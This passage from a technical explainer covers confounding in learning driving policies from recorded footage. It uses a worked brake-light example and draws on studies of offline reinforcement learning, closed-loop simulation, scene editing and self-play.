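In the example, the worst-case car brakes on every approach. It would stop only if the upper bound for not braking fell below 0.05, which requires drivers to brake in fewer than 5% of clips. Suppose instead that drivers still brake in 26% of clips, but their braking has nothing to do with the lead car, which merges in 2% of cases whatever they do. The bounds for not braking are then 0.015 to 0.275, almost the same as before. The car still brakes every time and loses 5 per approach, although driving on would lose only 2, because it can't tell from the footage alone whether braking is necessary.

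Braking isn't a safe default on a real road either, because the car behind may not react in time. If the engineer includes a rear-end collision as a possible result of braking, with a penalty of 100, the limit for braking drops to −75.3 again and the car drives on. A worst-case policy can therefore depend more on which disasters the engineer includes than on the footage.

The Atari results give a rough idea of how much performance the causal version can lose. It scored below the demonstrator in 5 of the 12 games, by 40% in Breakout and 20% in Boxing, where it fought defensively on the half of the ring it could see. But it beat the demonstrator in the other seven, and we can infer little from game scores about how needless braking affects following traffic.

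### Combining data from different roads

A second dataset can replace an assumed worst case with evidence, even if it comes from somewhere else. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, combine several datasets, each incomplete, to learn a policy for a setting that may match none of them. They mention unrecorded road or weather conditions that affect both a driver's braking and the chance of an accident. Their method works in three stages:

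1. Draw a causal diagram that marks which mechanisms differ between the settings.
2. Use instruments, proxies and similar variables to estimate the parts that stay the same, taking each part from a dataset that can supply it.
3. Choose the policy with the best worst-case value, given the remaining sampling error.

Pessimism is more useful here than in CQL because the method corrects for the hidden cause before it allows for sampling error. In the simplest case, the policy's shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data. The version for sequences of decisions adds assumptions about the form of the dynamics. Liao and colleagues report that numerical experiments support the method.

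In the indicator example, data from cars that log indicator lights could show how often a lead car merges for each combination of light and braking. A roadside count could show how often lead cars signal on the roads where the policy will drive. If they signal in 40% of approaches instead of 20%, the merge probability without braking becomes 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.252.

This is correct only if the merge probabilities for each state of the light are the same on both roads. They probably differ if drivers on the two roads have different signalling habits. On a road with more unsignalled merges, the light might still be on in 20% of approaches, but the chance of a merge with the light off might be 0.13 instead of 0.02. The learner would then carry over an estimate of 0.136 for not braking, when the true figure is 0.224.

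## Letting the policy act in closed-loop tests and training

Even combined datasets contain only actions that other people chose. To find out what a policy's own actions do, an engineer has to let it drive, usually in a simulator first. The result then depends on how the simulated drivers around it behave, which engineers often model from the same kind of footage.

### Agreement with the driver

In an open-loop test, the policy's actions don't affect what happens next, because the next situation in the recording followed from what the driver did. A low error therefore can't show that the policy has learned what its actions cause.

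In the indicator example, a policy that never brakes agrees with the drivers in 74% of clips, and one that always brakes agrees in 26%. But never braking loses 13.6 per approach, while always braking loses 5. The open-loop test therefore ranks the worse policy higher, however much footage is used.

*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a camera-based policy with several mixtures of imitation and reinforcement learning, then let each version drive through 337 simulated scenes. The version trained only by imitation stayed closest to the human driver's path but had the highest collision ratio. Its average deviation from that path was 0.238, compared with 0.257 for the safest mixture, and its collision ratio was 0.229, compared with 0.089. Both measures come from closed-loop drives, so this isn't a direct comparison of open-loop and closed-loop tests.

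The make-up of the dataset can also produce a low open-loop error. Most recorded paths in nuScenes are straight, so a model that rarely turns can still have a low average error. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) compared an ordinary vision-language model (a network that takes in images and text and answers in text) with a version that had learned to reason about what would have happened in other circumstances. In the 2,286 test cases where the recorded driver moved at least 30 centimetres sideways, the ordinary version predicted such a movement 17.9% of the time and the reasoning version only 6.0%. Oh and Lee also cite CausalDriveBench, a benchmark on which models' accuracy on causal questions was unrelated to their accuracy in predicting paths.

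### Who drives the other cars

A closed-loop test needs something to control the surrounding traffic. The simplest option is to replay the recorded paths, as Henaff and colleagues did with I-80 traffic. The replayed cars don't react to the policy, so the test can make the policy look more dangerous or safer than it is.

Another option is to write rules. Many simulators use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets each car's acceleration from its speed v and the gap s to the car ahead:

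dv/dt = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s\* / s)²]

Here a is the car's maximum acceleration, v₀ is its desired speed, s\* is its desired gap, and δ controls how sharply its acceleration falls near the desired speed. The engineer knows every cause in this traffic, but real drivers may respond differently.

The remaining option is a traffic model trained on recordings. Its cars move more like human-driven cars, but the model may have learned the wrong effects because the same information was missing from its training data. The table shows how often the lead car would merge in each kind of test, based on the invented indicator clips.

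| Traffic in the test | Policy never brakes | Policy always brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Rules that keep every car in its lane | 0% | 0% |
| Learned from footage without the light | 3.6% | 56% |
| Real drivers | 13.6% | 17.6% |

The learned traffic again makes never braking look better than braking. A policy that made this mistake during training would pass the test because the simulator has the same error. Replay leads to the right decision here because the lead driver's merging hardly depends on what the car behind does, but it would be a poor guide to whether a driver in the next lane will make room.

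Rules can include indicators in the simulation, an advantage the table doesn't show. A model trained on highD can't learn to signal because the dataset doesn't record indicators. With rules, an engineer can add them to the simulated cars and use data logged in instrumented cars to set how often the simulated cars signal and merge.

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested the same planners in all these kinds of traffic, using 1,000 highly interactive scenes from Waymo's recordings. A planner scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal, and otherwise scores up to 100 for comfort and lane-keeping. One planner learned by *self-play*, in which a single policy controls every car in the scene and practises against itself. The imitation planner is SMART, which also controls the cars in the learned traffic.

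| Planner | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Self-play traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules (PDM) | 20.6 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 29.1 |
| Imitation (SMART) | 37.7 | 27.7 | 36.2 | 33.3 |
| Self-play | 38.8 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 59.5 |

The self-play planner beats the imitation planner by 19 points in IDM traffic but by only 1 point in replayed traffic. The imitation planner probably does best in replay because the replayed cars move as they did around the human driver it copies. Results also depend on the choice of scenes. The self-play planner outscored the rule-based planner on the interactive scenes, but on 1,000 randomly chosen scenes in IDM traffic, the rule-based planner scored 63.7 and the self-play planner 58.8.

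A single closed-loop score therefore depends on an assumption about other drivers. Running all three tests shows which policies rely on that assumption, but agreement between the tests proves little if all three omit the same lamp.

### Editing the scene

Engineers can also change one thing in a recorded scene and see whether the model's output changes. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) did this by deleting road users that hadn't influenced the driver. Five people watched each 20-second scene from Waymo's recordings, and a road user counted as relevant if any of the five marked it. On average, only 13% of road users counted as relevant.

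The researchers then deleted all the others and used several models to predict the path of the car that had made the recording. They measured error as the distance between the recorded path and the best of six predictions. The average error rose by only 2% to 8% because many predictions got better, which offset much of the increase in others. The error in each scene changed, up or down, by an average of 25% to 38% of the original error.

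The models' error changed more when the researchers deleted relevant road users (0.145 metres) than when they deleted the same number of irrelevant ones (0.051 metres). Roelofs and colleagues suggest several reasons for the remaining sensitivity, including that nearly empty scenes may be rare in training and that a model may use parked cars to infer where the road runs, even though it also receives a map. Randomly removing stationary road users during training reduced one model's sensitivity from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and also lowered its ordinary error.

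Some of the deleted cars may have mattered. In a queue, the labellers had to mark only the car directly ahead, but an attentive driver watches the brake lights further up. A policy may also be right to respond to a car that didn't influence the human, for instance if that car slows for ice that the policy can't detect.

An engineer could test a policy's response to brake lights in the same way, by switching on the lead car's brake light in a camera image and checking that the policy plans to slow down. A policy trained on highD or NGSIM can't respond to the light, because brake lights aren't among its inputs. For those policies, the engineer can instead shorten the gap to the lead car, as long as they also adjust the recent positions to keep the scene physically possible.

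Oh and Lee used such edits to test whether language-based reasoning helps a model find causes. They trained five vision-language models on accident videos to describe the scene and then choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. Some versions also had to explain, before choosing, how the accident could have been avoided if its cause had been absent. They then masked part of the video before the collision, covering either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a patch of background.

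People changed their decisions mainly when the cause disappeared. Most of the models didn't make this distinction. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, changed its decision in 52.4% of cases when the researchers masked the cause, 54.6% when they masked an irrelevant object and 51.9% when they masked background. Without the extra reasoning, all three figures were about 46%. Any mask seems to change this model's decisions so often that a small additional effect from masking the real cause could go unnoticed, but a large one would have shown up.

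The reasoning mainly made the model more cautious. In videos without an accident, the model chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, compared with 25% without the reasoning. Further training with rewards didn't remove the difference. On a test of dangerous scenes, this caution could be mistaken for a better understanding of danger.

Edits like these show what a policy responds to. A policy can respond to all the right things and still have learned the wrong effects of braking, an error that shows up only when the policy acts.

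### Why the learner's own actions are different

According to Schulte and Poupart, ordinary statistics measure the effects of actions when the policy that produced the data and the policy in training rely on the same observations, a condition they call *observation-equivalence*. A learner that acts for itself meets this condition because it has access to all the causes of its own actions. Recordings of other people can also meet it, as records of expert Go games do, because the players and the learner all see the whole board.

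A test car can lose this advantage in several ways:

- **Takeovers:** A safety driver who brakes on seeing an indicator that the software can't read brings the hidden cause back. Deleting those moments from the log doesn't help, because it removes the approaches most likely to have ended badly.
- **Deleted inputs:** If the old policy read the lamps and the engineer trains a new one without that column, the lamps become a hidden common cause. The same happens if the old policy used several seconds of history and the new one uses only the current moment.
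- **Missing actions:** A policy that always brakes in a certain situation produces no data on what happens there if it doesn't.

Even with good data, a learner that can't see the indicator light can estimate only an average effect. It can find that not braking leads to a merge in 13.6% of approaches, but not that the figure is 60% when the indicator is on. Schulte and Poupart also exclude questions asked in hindsight, such as whether braking would have prevented a crash that has already happened. Answering these requires a causal model, even if the learner chose its own action.

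A road experiment could meet the condition without much danger. Whenever coasting and very light braking are both safe, the car picks one at random and records what the surrounding drivers do. However, the experiment would need many trials. In the indicator example, braking raises the chance of a merge from 13.6% to 17.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, an experiment would need about 1,300 approaches for each action, and nearly four times as many if gentler braking had half the effect. It would also show only how drivers respond to mild actions in calm traffic. A test track allows harder braking, but the other drivers there know they are in an experiment.

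### Adding live experience to footage

Live experience is expensive and footage is plentiful, so it makes sense to use both, but pooling them wastes the live data. Suppose a car makes 100 live approaches without braking and the lead car merges in 14. Adding these to the 7,400 recorded clips without braking gives 278 merges in 7,500, or 3.7%. This is barely above the 3.6% estimated from the footage alone, whereas the live data alone would give 14%.

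Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data*, keep the two sources apart inside a single model:

1. Label every recorded drive as footage or live.
2. Fit one model with a hidden state to all the drives. The way the hidden state changes, and the way it produces observations, must be the same for both labels. In the footage the choice of action may depend on the hidden state, but in the live drives it may depend only on what the car observed.
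3. To predict the result of an action, estimate the hidden state from the car's own history under the live label, and run the model forward from there.

The footage limits the conclusions that the learner can draw from live data. In their example, a light is red 60% of the time. Button A opens a door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind learner watches someone who can see the light press A 90% of the time when it is red and 40% of the time when it is green. From these recordings, the worst-case formula used earlier for merges puts the chance that A opens the door between 0.54 and 0.84, and the chance that B does between 0.24 and 0.94. If the learner then tries each button ten times and each opens the door half the time, it can raise its estimate for A from 0.5 to the lower bound of 0.54 and correctly prefer A.

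In tests on this door and a standard puzzle about a hidden tiger, the method had 512 recorded samples and varying amounts of live data. It learned an accurate model from fewer live samples than a learner that ignored the recordings or one that pooled all the data. Both problems are very small, and fitting a hidden state to real traffic would be much harder.

The benefit also depends on how tight the limits from the footage are. For not braking, the footage allows a merge probability anywhere from 0.026 to 0.286. The 100 live approaches alone narrow it to roughly 0.08 to 0.22, so the footage adds little to the estimate. Comparing the two sources can still reveal a hidden common cause. If there were none, the live figure would match the 3.6% in the footage, apart from chance, so the live figure of 14% is strong evidence of one.

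Footage contributes more if it records the cause. Wang, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data*, consider recordings that contain enough of the cause to block the backdoor paths, while the live learner can't see it. This would fit drone video with hand-labelled lamps and a car that can't read lamps. Before each live drive, their algorithm does the following:

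1. Fit one regression for the value of each action to both sources. Footage rows use the recorded cause, and live rows use its average for the situation.
2. Add a bonus to actions whose value is still uncertain given all the data.
3. Drive with the actions that have the highest totals, and add the results to the live data.

The researchers measure *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always using the best policy. They prove that, with high probability, regret is at most about Δ × √(d³H³T), where d is the number of features in the regression, H is the number of decisions in a drive and T is the number of live decisions so far. The factor Δ shrinks as the footage becomes more informative. In a simple case with far more footage than live driving, quadrupling the footage halves this limit on regret.

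The proof assumes linear relationships and a known distribution for the hidden cause. A second version, for footage that doesn't record the cause at all, needs a recorded intermediate variable for the front-door formula. The bonus is a bigger obstacle on a road, since it sends the car towards actions that are rare in the footage, and some are rare because careful drivers avoid them. An engineer would have to rule out dangerous actions first, and the proof doesn't cover that restriction.

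### Practice in reconstructed scenes

Most closed-loop training takes place in simulators, where crashes cause no real harm. Gao and colleagues selected 4,305 clips of dense, risky traffic from 2,000 hours of human driving. They rebuilt each clip with *3D Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs, so that a computer can draw what the cameras would see from a slightly different position. They trained the policy in 3,968 of these scenes and tested it in the other 337.

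The policy first learned to recognise road features and imitate drivers. It then alternated between reinforcement learning and imitation, taking four reinforcement learning steps for each imitation step. It lost reward for hitting a moving or stationary obstacle, and for straying too far from the human driver's position or heading. The researchers also added direct hints, such as making braking more likely after a collision ahead.

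| Final stage of training | Collision ratio |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.229 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.143 |
| Both, four to one | 0.089 |
| Both, without the penalty for hitting moving obstacles | 0.238 |
| Both, without the hints | 0.249 |
| Both, with the hints replacing the usual reinforcement-learning objective | 0.187 |

The ratios correspond to collisions in about 77 of the 337 scenes for imitation and about 30 for the full method, a difference far too large to be chance. Gao and colleagues present reinforcement learning as a way to capture causes that imitation misses, but their comparisons suggest that this only partly explains the improvement. Without the penalty for hitting moving obstacles, reinforcement learning did no better than imitation, so much of the gain came from telling the policy what to avoid. The hints also mattered, and these came from the researchers'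 knowledge of braking and steering.

The policy correctly learned how braking and steering move its own car, because the simulator calculates those effects. It couldn't learn how other drivers react, because the other cars replay their recorded paths. One of the hints even encourages the policy to speed up after a collision from behind. That makes sense in replayed traffic, where the car behind never brakes in response, but a real driver usually would. The researchers acknowledge the replayed traffic as a limitation.

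### Self-play

In self-play, the other cars react to the policy's driving. GIGAFLOW, a self-play system that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in 2025, learns without human demonstrations. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), its developers reported that it drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car collided or left the road. In the same paper, an attempt to reproduce this result in another simulator fell short.

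No human chose the actions in this training, so a driver's view of a brake light can't bias the learned effects. But these are effects on simulated drivers, who may react differently from people. *SHRED* (2026) notes that GIGAFLOW's road users share vehicle dynamics and a way of choosing goals, and differ mainly in the settings given to one shared network. The self-play planner of Distelzweig and colleagues did clearly best among cars trained like itself, which fits this concern. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such policies may fail to coordinate safely with people.

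Variety of experience probably explains much of self-play's success. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) points out that self-play produces many dangerous encounters that rarely occur in human recordings. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained without human data caused a collision in 42.8% of tests in IDM traffic after practising on 10 maps, 5.8% after 1,000 and 3.8% after 50,000. All of these policies learned from their own actions, so removing hidden causes can't explain the differences between them. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced the collision rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, even though human recordings can reintroduce hidden causes.

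The information gap can also return when a policy leaves the simulator. *Pictura* (2026) observes that agents in large-scale self-play receive a description of the traffic that few on-board sensors could supply. If a camera-based policy copies such an agent, it is again learning from a demonstrator that sees more than it does.

A researcher could measure how much a policy benefits from learning the correct effects of actions by hiding the indicator lights from the learner and collecting two datasets in the same simulator. In one, a demonstrator who sees the lights chooses when to brake. In the other, the simulator brakes at random, but as often as the demonstrator does in each situation the learner can distinguish. Both datasets would then cover the same situations and actions, with the same reward, so any consistent difference between the resulting policies would come from the hidden lights.
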